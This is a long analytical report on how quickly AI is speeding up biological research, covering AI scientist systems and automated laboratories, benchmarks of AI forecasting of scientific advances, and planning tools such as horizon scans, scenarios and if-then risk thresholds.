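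Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents, built on the Gemini 2.0 language model, that propose, debate and revise hypotheses. People do the laboratory work. In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five of the 30 top-ranked proposals, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Nature Asia cautions that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing. The system's other laboratory tests concerned liver disease and antibiotic resistance, and Google Research says that experts guided all of them.

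Three successes out of five are hard to interpret. With so few drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and experts had already left out 25 of the proposals. Many drugs kill cells in a dish, so to measure what Co-Scientist adds, a forecaster would need to know how often drugs that experts choose without it pass the same test.

Robin, from FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. Its agents searched for existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. They also proposed follow-up experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*). FutureHouse (2025) reports that tests in human retinal cells supported the agents' ideas. The team told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference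 to a move in the board game Go with which an AI program surprised expert players in 2016.

The journal *Nature* published both systems on 19 May 2026, a year after FutureHouse had announced Robin's result.

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, the robot that followed Adam. The newer system also studies yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), an article the university published on 30 September, reports that the system identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its ideas with little human intervention. King and a colleague expect such systems to support scientists rather than replace them for now. The article is evidence that a language model can work inside such a loop, but it gives no success rate or cycle time, so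 it doesn't show how well or how fast the system works.

### Laboratories that cannot switch tasks

The GPT-5 study is consistent with the view of NTI's experts that cloud laboratories can automate particular workflows but not a researcher's full range of tasks. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol, and the software kept GPT-5's designs within fixed limits. By contrast, a person who got a strange result might look at the sample under a microscope, borrow a different instrument or drop the question.

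Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, considers flexibility the main attraction of the company's robots. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a demonstration in February 2026 in which people at a conference typed suggestions for experiments in plain language. The laboratory was running dozens of experiments that afternoon. The demonstration shows progress in rearranging steps the machines are already programmed to perform, but it doesn't show that they can handle a step nobody has programmed or determine when a different type of experiment is needed.

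People are also still needed to handle unexpected faults. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials rather than biological products, runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But the work stops when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always restart it, so a graduate student gets an alert, even at night.

Small error rates add up over long experiments. If robots complete each step without help 99% of the time, they will finish only 37% of 100-step runs without help. At 99.9% per step, they will finish 90%. The average time between human interventions may therefore be a better measure of progress than the number of experiments per day.

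### Turning a demonstration into a forecast

A forecaster can start by counting the steps that happened without people, which is four of the eight in the table above. The count depends on how finely the forecaster divides the work, so it is mainly useful for comparing studies against the same list of steps. If a similar study in 2028 needed people only to choose the problem and load the ingredients, the count would rise to six.

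Forecasters also need to know how long a cycle takes and how much it costs. The last three rounds of the GPT-5 study took two months, or about 20 days each, although a reaction normally needed only 20 hours to run. The reaction therefore took less than a twentieth of the time, and the rest presumably went on design, preparation, waiting for machines and handling the large number of plates. Smith and colleagues report that materials cost more than staff in such laboratories, so cheaper AI would not make a round much cheaper.

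The slowest step then limits the whole cycle. Suppose that planning and analysis take up a share p of a cycle, and AI makes them k times as fast while everything else stays the same. The whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a ten-day research cycle has four days of planning and analysis and six days of laboratory work. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times as fast, they take 0.4 days and the full cycle takes 6.4 days, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did them instantly, the cycle would still take six days, or about 1.7 times as fast. A forecaster who expects AI to keep improving but laboratory work to stay the same should not predict a greater speedup than that.

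*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to an entire hypothetical research project lasting 36 months. The project consists of 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three months of waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up.

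| Mental work | Laboratory work | Total time | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 36 months | 1× |
| 2× as fast | 2× as fast | 19.5 months | 1.8× |
| 100× as fast | Unchanged | 12.2 months | 3× |
| 100× as fast | 25× as fast | 3.6 months | 10× |

The second row is their estimate of what current AI could achieve, and the last row is a scenario for very advanced systems. In that scenario, the three months of waiting make up five-sixths of the project, up from a twelfth originally.

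Eight senior biomedical researchers told Hebenstreit's team that mental work had taken 73% of the time on their own projects. If that work went ten times as fast, a whole project would go 2.9 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times in the ten-day example. The share is higher than in that example because it covers everything except running the experiments, including ethics approval, writing and publication. Much of that time is spent waiting. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a review. An AI that wrote reviews instantly would save very little time unless journals also changed how they work.

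In practice, speeding up one step can shorten a whole project by much less. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a cloud laboratory that claims to produce publishable data 90 times as fast as usual, in 24 hours instead of three months. By the laboratory's own figures, the time to publication only halved, from about two years to one. An automated protein engineering project took six months, including shipping delays. Its developers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Only the six-month figure was measured, so forecasters should treat the shorter ones as predictions.

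Seven of the eight researchers thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments, and all seven who answered thought a 100-fold speedup was too high for designing them. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people are too few to represent biomedical research, but a forecaster can check a particular field for the delays they described.

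### Ways past the limit

The formula assumes that a project still needs the same number of laboratory cycles. A project that needs ten cycles of ten days each takes 100 days. Faster planning and analysis alone reduce this to 64 days, and also halving the number of cycles reduces it to 32.

Evidence on whether AI needs fewer experiments than human scientists is mixed. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 system that optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. A competent scientist would not have tried every combination either, so the saving compared with a person is less than 93%. The system in the GPT-5 study used many more experiments than Jewett's group had, though it also achieved a lower cost.

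Running experiments in parallel can help too. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once and completed 688 experiments in eight days, which would have taken nearly a year by hand at half a day each. No single result arrived sooner, so parallel runs help most when the experiments do not depend on one another. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. Beam has a commercial interest in that view, but it is a reasonable objection to measuring discovery by experiments per day.

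Better simulation could replace some laboratory work. If it did so in six of the ten cycles, and the simulations fit within the 0.4 days each cycle takes for planning and analysis, the project would take 28 days. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left this possibility out, so their factor of ten is not an upper limit on what AI could do. Replacing experiments on living cells still looks distant, though, because virtual cells do not yet reliably beat simple methods.

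### How far to trust a demonstration

Developers usually choose the task, and they can choose one that their system is likely to do well. Suppose a company tries five research tasks and publishes only successes. It has a 67% chance of having something to publish if its system has a 20% chance of succeeding at each task, and is almost certain to have something if that chance is 80%. A reader who thought the two kinds of system equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the better one from 50% to only about 60% after seeing a success. If the company had named a single task in advance, the same success should raise it to 80%.

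The companies reporting these results also have a commercial interest in them. Employees of OpenAI and Ginkgo wrote the GPT-5 study, which promotes products from both companies. They did publish many details that make the success less clear-cut, including the human work and the flawed plates. Lila's claim to have developed an experimental cancer treatment at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort is harder to assess, because nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

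Academic laboratories can overstate their results as well. In 2023 researchers reported in *Nature* that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Checking the results took people much longer than the robots had taken to produce them.

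AI systems have done less well in independent tests, at least in research done on a computer. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems three problems to solve alone, then worked on the same problems themselves with AI as an assistant. The systems working alone mostly failed, but one matched the human expert on the third problem, predicting the properties of possible drugs from small data sets.

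One of the systems was Kosmos. Scientists had rated 79.4% of the statements in its earlier reports as accurate, and its developers' collaborators had estimated that one long run did about six months' work. Gulluoglu's team asked it to find out why some patients with inflammatory diseases do not respond to treatment. After eight hours it produced a convincing report that claimed several major discoveries. But it had missed important data sets and treated two nearly identical ones as independent, so testing its conclusions on the second was not a real check.

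The people did only modestly better than Kosmos. When Kosmos received a data set they had prepared, its predictions for patients from a study it had not trained on scored 0.51, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. The human-led models scored 0.61 to 0.63. Kosmos had only a short prompt, and a user who knew the system well might have got better results.

A fixed set of problems makes failures visible. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 137 simulated biochemical systems. The models could change the starting amounts of chemicals, observe the results and propose the missing reactions. All six did worse as the systems became more complex. Those models are now out of date, and a simulation leaves out physical problems such as jammed racks and spoiled samples.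 But forecasters can calculate a success rate from such a test and rerun the test with newer models, which they can't do with a single demonstration that a company chose to publish.

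## AI systems as forecasters of scientific advances

An AI system that can plan experiments might also forecast which scientific advances will happen and when. Research funders would find such forecasts useful. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, while an AI system can produce forecasts on demand. In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about politics and business. They have done much worse at predicting scientific advances, although part of the gap comes from how researchers tested them.

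### A benchmark made from published papers

The main evidence comes from CUSP, a benchmark that Wu, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026). It covers 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, of which 1,234 are in biology. The advances in the natural sciences come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. GPT-4o turned the summary of each paper into questions, and a second model checked them.

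A fair test must use advances that cannot appear in the model's training data. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training does not work, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found with general forecasting questions. Models given this instruction averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on events from before their training data ended, compared with 0.24 on later events. People found the two sets about equally hard, so the models' forecasts evidently still drew on the training data they were told to ignore. The main CUSP results therefore count only advances published after each model's training data ended.

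CUSP has four kinds of question. One paper, from December 2025, described compounds that made painkillers work better in mice without worsening their effects on breathing. It produced these questions:

- **Whether:** Will a method achieve this by December 2025? GPT-5.4 said no. It then said yes to an altered version of the claim, which counted as false.
- **How:** Which of four approaches is most likely to work? GPT-5.4 chose the wrong one.
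- **Design:** What method could solve the problem? Another language model graded the proposal out of ten.
- **When:** In which month will it happen? GPT-5.4 said November 2029, almost four years too late.

### Better at mechanisms than at dates

GPT-5.4 usually did better than this at choosing the mechanism. Guessing would score 25% on those questions and 50% on the yes/no questions.

| Model | End of training data | Right mechanism | Right on yes/no | Median date error |
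|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months late |

Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 said yes to 63.5% of the true statements and 60.3% of the false ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. When true and false statements count equally, it scores 51.6%, compared with 50% for answering no to every yes/no question. Without that weighting, always answering no would score 57.0%, because 57% of the statements are false. GPT-5.4 was also overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 70%.

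The high score on mechanisms depends partly on the right answer being among the listed options. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, it scored 6.2 out of 10 for technical detail but 3.3 for resembling what the scientists had done. These grades are rough, because the grading model's scores correlated only weakly with those of human graders.

Llama 3.3 was the worst model at mechanisms but had the smallest median date error. The small error was probably luck, because many of its predictions fell around mid-2025, well inside the period the test covered.

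For biology, Wu and colleagues combine advances from before and after each model's training data ended, which should favour the models. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism 81.9% of the time and answered 52.3% of the yes/no questions correctly. Its dates were much worse in biology than in AI research. With d as the error in months, the score for a date is

score = exp(−0.1 × d)

GPT-5.4 averaged 0.19 in biology, about what a forecaster would score by missing every date by 16 months. It averaged 0.47 in AI, which corresponds to missing every date by seven or eight months. Among branches of biology with at least ten papers, genetic engineering had the lowest average score across the six models, at 0.11, but it had only about a dozen papers.

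### Why a mechanism does not give a date

Existing knowledge of chemistry and biology narrows down how a problem could be solved. A model that has read thousands of papers on a receptor, for example, can rule out approaches that have already failed. When a result appears depends on factors such as which laboratories are working on the problem, when they started, how many attempts fail, and when they publish. Little of this information is available in published work before the result itself is published.

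Suppose everyone knows that an approach will work and that the project takes three years. One laboratory is doing it, but outsiders know only that it started between the beginning of 2023 and the end of 2025. The result is then equally likely to arrive at any time from 2026 through 2028, and even the best single guess, mid-2027, will be wrong by nine months on average. Real forecasters also do not know whether the approach will work or how long the project will take.

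AlphaFold2 is a real example, since AlQuraishi knew an important part of its method beforehand and still expected its accuracy years too late.

### Objections to the result

These results may not hold for newer models. The study tested none newer than GPT-5.4, and results for later models on CUSP do not seem to be public yet. Among the models tested, newer ones were much better at mechanisms but no better at yes/no questions. The average score for predicting dates in biology rose only from 0.14 for GPT-4o to 0.19 for GPT-5.4, whose training data may also have included more of the papers. This small gain gives little reason to expect the next model to predict dates well, although two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

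The models in the main test also had no search tools. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the test with two kinds of web search. One returned only pages from before the end of the model's training data. The other was unrestricted, so the model could find the paper itself. These are GPT-5.4's results on 123 later advances:

| | No search | Earlier pages only | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
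| Right mechanism | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Right on yes/no | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Earlier pages hardly helped with dates, while unrestricted search helped a great deal. One would expect this if the date questions were clear but their answers were hard to predict.

The yes/no questions look much less sound, since GPT-5.4 scored only 55% even when it could look up the answer. In one case it found the right paper on catalysts but answered yes because it missed a condition about particle size that the question writers had added. GPT-4o reached 78% with unrestricted search, so many of the questions have findable answers. But a statement counts as false if the paper's summary does not support it, even though another laboratory may have shown it to be true. GPT-5.4's 49.1% therefore partly reflects reading errors and doubtful questions, and is weaker evidence of poor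 forecasting than the date results.

Selection is a problem for the dates too, because every advance in the date questions had happened by March 2026. If 100 possible advances each had an even chance of arriving within a year, with a constant hazard rate, about 33 would arrive in the first seven months, roughly the time between the end of GPT-5.4's training data and the end of the test. A forecaster who correctly gave a median of 12 months for all 100 would have predicted too late a date for those 33, by almost nine months on average. GPT-5.4's predictions were 9.5 months late on average, so selection could explain all of their lateness.

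Selection does not explain why the model's predicted dates were so scattered. Only 36% fell within a year of the correct month. Together with the median error, this implies that at least one in seven was more than a year too early, and therefore earlier than the end of the model's training data.

To test whether people could forecast better than GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues gave both the same background evidence about 100 advances in AI. People got 73.0% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% of the mechanisms, compared with 40.0%. They were also better at predicting dates. However, the people answered after many of the events had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but could still have had general knowledge of the period, whereas GPT-4o's training data ended in 2023. The study did not compare AI with biologists on biology, so its results don't establish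 which forecasts that subject better.

### Success in general forecasting contests

AI systems now do very well on ordinary forecasting questions. The Metaculus Cup asks people and AI systems about fifty questions each season, such as who will win an election in Nepal (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest, ahead of two people (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In September AI systems finished first and second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

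Metaculus also runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the May to August 2026 contest by 0.26 points per question. The difference is far too small to rule out luck. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

One team may still be better than the other despite the statistical tie. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring contest runs from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

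Results on ForecastBench, another benchmark, are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, who had last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024. Some of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the market questions include some that a database can settle, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

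These contests differ from CUSP in ways that help AI systems. Their horizons are short, with every question in the spring contest between bots and professionals resolving by the end of May. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, for which the previous quarter's figure is a good starting point.

Bot makers also get frequent feedback. They could check their systems against 297 scored questions in a single season and adjust them for the next, while someone forecasting when a virtual cell will be built may wait years for one result.

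The news also covers most of the events in the contest questions. The bot that won the spring contest searched news and other web sources in several ways at once and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus does not claim that this is why it won, but the approach suits questions about elections and companies. It would probably help less with questions about a laboratory's unpublished experiments, which journalists rarely report on.

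Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a question that closes in six weeks, but over several years it can lead a forecaster to underestimate the chance of a breakthrough, especially in a field that is speeding up.

Questions about AI in biology combine two subjects that are hard to forecast, AI and biology. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's example is their summer 2026 forecast, which gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Funders also need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if they paid for more data. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander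 that they still expected top superforecasters to do better than AI on conditional questions.

### What a newer model would have to show

A high score on the existing CUSP questions would not be enough to show that a newer model can forecast advances, since it may have read the papers. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, reports large changes in scores on questions about awards when the events came after the end of the training data. One model's score fell by almost 18 percentage points and several others' rose by more than ten, though the later questions may also have differed in difficulty.

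A convincing test would use questions written before anyone knew the answers, including many about advances that never arrive. On 500 yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, a score of 55% would probably not be luck, but it would be of little use to a funder. The 73% that people achieved on AI advances is a more sensible target. For dates, about half of the advances should arrive before the model's median forecasts, with those that have not arrived still counted in the total. The model should also beat a simple hazard rate taken from past cases, and biologists should answer the same questions with the same evidence for comparison.

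Such a test could start with short horizons. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a test in which a model names five ideas on a topic, and graders check whether papers from the next three months match them. This gives quick feedback on the model's predictions of what researchers will try, but a matching paper does not show that the idea has scientific value.

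CUSP now includes some questions about the future. In April 2026, the record on a test of how well AI agents operate a computer was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Another question is which drug designed mainly by AI will be the first to win US approval.

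## Horizon scans, scenarios and if-then plans

Neither people nor AI systems have predicted well when developments in biology would happen, but funders and agencies still have to make decisions. They can plan without settling on one date by watching for early signs of a development, testing a policy against several possible futures, or deciding in advance what to do once AI reaches a stated capability.

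### How the Nuclear Threat Initiative makes its scans

A horizon scan is a regular, structured review of literature and expert opinion to spot developments early. The Nuclear Threat Initiative aims to publish one on AI and biology every six months. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* describes three sources for each scan:

- published work, including papers, preprints, model evaluations and company disclosures
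- about 10 to 20 experts from universities, industry and policy, some of whom also took part in earlier scans
- a working group that comments on the draft and points out gaps

Interviews can reveal developments that have not yet been published in journals. But the scans do not report how many experts held each view, and so give no median or range. Inviting the same experts back makes successive scans easier to compare, though they may be reluctant to change their earlier answers.

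For the Winter 2025-2026 scan, Teran interviewed experts in late 2025, and NTI published the results in March 2026. These were the main predictions for the next 6 to 18 months:

- AI agents become much better at using biological software, especially for data analysis, but lag in designing proteins and organisms.
- Automated laboratories controlled by language models spread, moving towards rooms that need no people.
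- New protein and genome models produce working designs more reliably, so that researchers need fewer laboratory tests.
- More people use tools for designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target.
- Systems emerge that make, test and refine predicted proteins or genomes in a continuous loop.
- Commercial biodesign tools get better plain-language interfaces.

Teran expected that in two to five years, language models would run biological workflows at least as well as human experts. Researchers would describe a function they wanted, and AI would design a protein or organism and have an automated laboratory build it. Models would also seek out experimental data on the cases they handled least well.

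### What changed in spring

The Spring 2026 scan used evidence up to 1 April. NTI wrote that the trajectory from the earlier scan was continuing "largely as expected", but some predictions had changed. Laboratory automation had not produced the transformation some people had anticipated. The new 6-to-18-month forecast no longer mentioned rooms without people and predicted only further links between AI agents and laboratory systems.

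Unexpectedly, general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had done more than the specialised scientific agents of mid-2025 to make biological software easier to use. Meanwhile, some experts noticed a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

The emphasis for two to five years ahead moved to models that retrain themselves on the results of their own experiments. NTI thinks such systems might remove the need for wet-lab expertise, which now limits who can turn a computer design into a working biological system. Teran argues that advances that seem incremental individually are significant together.

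The scan was partly out of date before NTI published it. Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the cut-off, and NTI added a section on "step-changes" to a document that had described incremental progress. The winter predictions also did not include a leading AI company withholding its strongest model from the public, which happened the month after they came out.

### Scoring the winter predictions

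Predictions with phrases such as "significant improvements" can't be judged without a resolution criterion. Here are four of the predictions rewritten as questions with a deadline of 30 June 2027, about 18 months after the interviews.

| Prediction | Question | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents improve at data analysis | Will an AI agent score at least 80% on the original BixBench? | Yes (GPT-5.5, released in April) |
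| Genome models become more reliable | In a set of at least 100 AI-generated phage genomes, will at least 15% be viable? | Not yet |
| Laboratories need no people | Will a laboratory run ten kinds of biology experiment for 30 days without anyone entering the room? | Not yet |
| Closed loops emerge for proteins | Will an AI system choose proteins, have robots make and test them, and use the results to choose more, for three rounds? | Arguably yes, before the interviews |

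The prediction about agents is the most impressive because it covered where progress would be slow as well as where it would be fast. Data analysis improved quickly, while OpenAI's models showed no lasting gain on the company's DNA design test. However, the 80% threshold is open to hindsight bias because anyone choosing it now already knows that GPT-5.5 scored 80.5%.

The threshold for genomes is roughly three times the Evo team's success rate, and no published result appears to have reached it. Headlines can mislead a scorer by making old results look new. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wrote in September that scientists had "recently" shown that AI can produce novel viruses. This probably refers to the phages that the Evo team had first described a year earlier.

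Unstaffed laboratories look unlikely by the deadline, given how much work people still did in the GPT-5 study.

The prediction about closed loops was hardly a forecast, because the automated protein engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite had arguably met the criterion before Teran's interviews began. A stricter version, in which no person adjusts the materials or protocols between rounds, would have tested forecasting ability. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026), a blog post on AI in the life sciences, notes that *Nature* published three papers on AI scientists in one week that May, along with an editorial and a comment piece that raised objections. People did the laboratory work in two of the systems that *Nature* published that month, Co-Scientist and Robin, but such publicity makes closed loops seem to have just arrived.

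Two of the other predictions are too vague to judge. The first is "wider" deployment of binder design. The University of Washington released RFdiffusion3 as free software in December 2025, and *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion and Boltz $110 million. But funding does not measure use, and without a count of users in late 2025, nobody can say whether deployment became wider. The second prediction, better interfaces, is too easy to meet. GPT-Rosalind's plug-in, which connects it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, surely counts, but so would almost any new product.

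It is too early to score the scan as a whole. The 6-to-18-month period runs from about June 2026 to June 2027 if counted from the interviews, and ends in September 2027 if counted from publication. Until the period ends, the only predictions that can be scored are those that have come true, so any early tally will overstate the scan's accuracy. Teran also gave no probabilities, which rules out a Brier score even after the deadline.

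None of the two-to-five-year predictions is due before late 2027. One is that models will still struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data. It may never be possible to judge that prediction, because Teran does not say how large a success would prove it wrong.

### Five scenarios for 2030

A horizon scan looks for where current developments lead, while scenario planning describes several futures that could follow from the uncertainties. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates scenarios the office first developed in 2023.

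For the 2023 set, the office worked with more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team compared every pair of outcomes and removed combinations that did not make sense, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

In the 2026 edition, each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six factors: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The office rewrote all the scenarios and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. Biology comes up only briefly in each scenario.

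| Scenario | Capability score | What it describes for biology in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | AI contributes to drug discovery but rarely has original insights. Robots do repetitive tasks in controlled settings. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | AI has the same abilities, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and some people could misuse them. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | AI contributes important insights in biotechnology. Patients get AI-driven treatments and personal care plans. |
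| Transformation Economy | 3 | Scientific progress is similar, but two US companies develop the leading systems. |
| Take-Off | 5 | AI compresses decades of breakthroughs into years. Clinical trials are faster than ever but still a bottleneck. |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the most useful pair of scenarios for a biosecurity agency. AI is equally capable in both, but the danger is greater in Open Frontier because more people can get the models and remove their safeguards. A forecast of capability alone would not show this difference.

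The office deliberately left out likelihoods. It argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where experts do not agree on the right model or the odds. A practical reason is that the scenarios overlap. The future could combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Another is that the scenarios assume the UK government does nothing new, because they are meant to test what it might do.

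A detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true exactly. If each of the six scores independently had a one-in-three chance of being right, all six would be right about 0.14% of the time. But busy readers may treat five scenarios of similar length as equally likely, or plan only for the one they find most convincing.

Officials can use the scenarios to stress-test a policy by asking, for each future, whether the policy would still work, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. They can also work backwards from a future they want, or add a shock, such as safety tests turning out not to work for very general systems.

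The result of a scenario exercise depends on which futures it includes. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability from the start and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This is a sensible way to test whether the health service could cope with advanced AI, but it cannot show what happens if the department spends heavily on preparing for systems that arrive late. None of the full set of five scenarios tests a plan against AI that stops improving, because even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

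### Robust decision making

After stress-testing its policies, an agency still has to choose one. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a method for comparing policies across many futures to find one that does acceptably in most of them. Analysts usually generate hundreds or thousands of futures with a computer model. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, change the policy to deal with them, and run the comparison again.

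An example with three futures shows how this differs from choosing the option with the best average outcome. Suppose an agency must decide whether to build safeguards now against a risky AI capability that may arrive in 2027, 2030 or 2035. The table gives invented losses in millions of dollars, including the cost of the safeguards and any harm.

| | Arrives in 2027 | Arrives in 2030 | Arrives in 2035 | Expected loss |
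|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess probability | 10% | 40% | 50% | |
| Build now | 40 | 30 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Wait | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20.5 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For waiting, this is 10 + 8 + 2.5, or 20.5. An agency that maximises expected value, which here means minimising expected loss, should wait.

Now suppose the agency could absorb a loss of at most $50 million. Building now stays within that limit whenever the capability arrives, but waiting exceeds it if the capability arrives in 2027. Comparing regrets also favors building now. The regret of a policy is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the same future. Waiting has a regret of $60 million if the capability arrives in 2027. The largest regret from building now is $20 million, which occurs if the capability arrives in 2035.

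The agency can also work out which probabilities would change its decision. If the probabilities of the other two dates keep their 4-to-5 ratio, building now has the lower expected loss once the chance of arrival in 2027 is above about 21%. If credible forecasters give chances ranging from 10% to 30%, expected value doesn't determine whether to build now. If they all say 2%, paying for robustness starts to look wasteful.

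Looking for a robust plan still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the futures, estimate the losses and decide what counts as acceptable. A planner who adds a sufficiently terrible future can make almost any precaution look necessary, so the analysis should also show how the choice changes when that future is left out.

### If-then plans

An agency can often do better than either policy in the table by using an if-then plan, which ties a prepared response to a stated capability threshold instead of a date. Suppose the agency pays now for tests and to prepare the response, but acts only when the tests detect the capability. Its losses might be $48 million, $24 million and $9 million. The expected loss is then $18.9 million, which is lower than for waiting, and the worst case is within the $50 million limit.

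The most detailed proposal for biodesign tools is RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, dated 8 December 2026). It links several hazardous capabilities, and the thresholds at which they become a concern, to policy responses, and includes steps that policymakers can take beforehand. Berke, Haydon and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules could not respond in near real time.

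In 2025, before RAND's report, the US National Academies recommended an if-then approach for biodesign tools rather than broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Their assessment focused on what AI adds to a person's abilities, which they call ∆AI. Thresholds should measure this too, because a tool that does only what older software already did creates little new risk.

A usable plan needs a measure, a threshold, someone to run the test, an action and a deadline. Here is an invented example:

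*If a biodesign tool produces viable phage genomes in at least 15% of attempts, then an independent panel will assess the tool within 30 days, and its developer will not release a more capable version until the panel has reported.*

Computing power would be a simpler trigger because regulators can measure it before anyone tests a model, and it works fairly well for language models. But GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that it may not identify the riskiest biodesign tools, since nobody knows how well it predicts what these tools can do.

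Testing each tool alone may also miss what an AI agent could do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, focuses on tools that help with biological design or experimental planning, especially when an AI agent operates them. A tool that only specialists can run may fall below a threshold at release but cross it a year later, once an agent can run it for anyone. A plan should therefore require retesting when agents improve, even if the tool has not changed.

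### Thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have used if-then plans for language models for several years. Anthropic's relevant threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training create or obtain biological and similar weapons. OpenAI's similar "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and a higher level covers models that could help experts develop new ones. *AI and Biological Risk* describes the two companies' evaluations as the most thorough published by August 2025.

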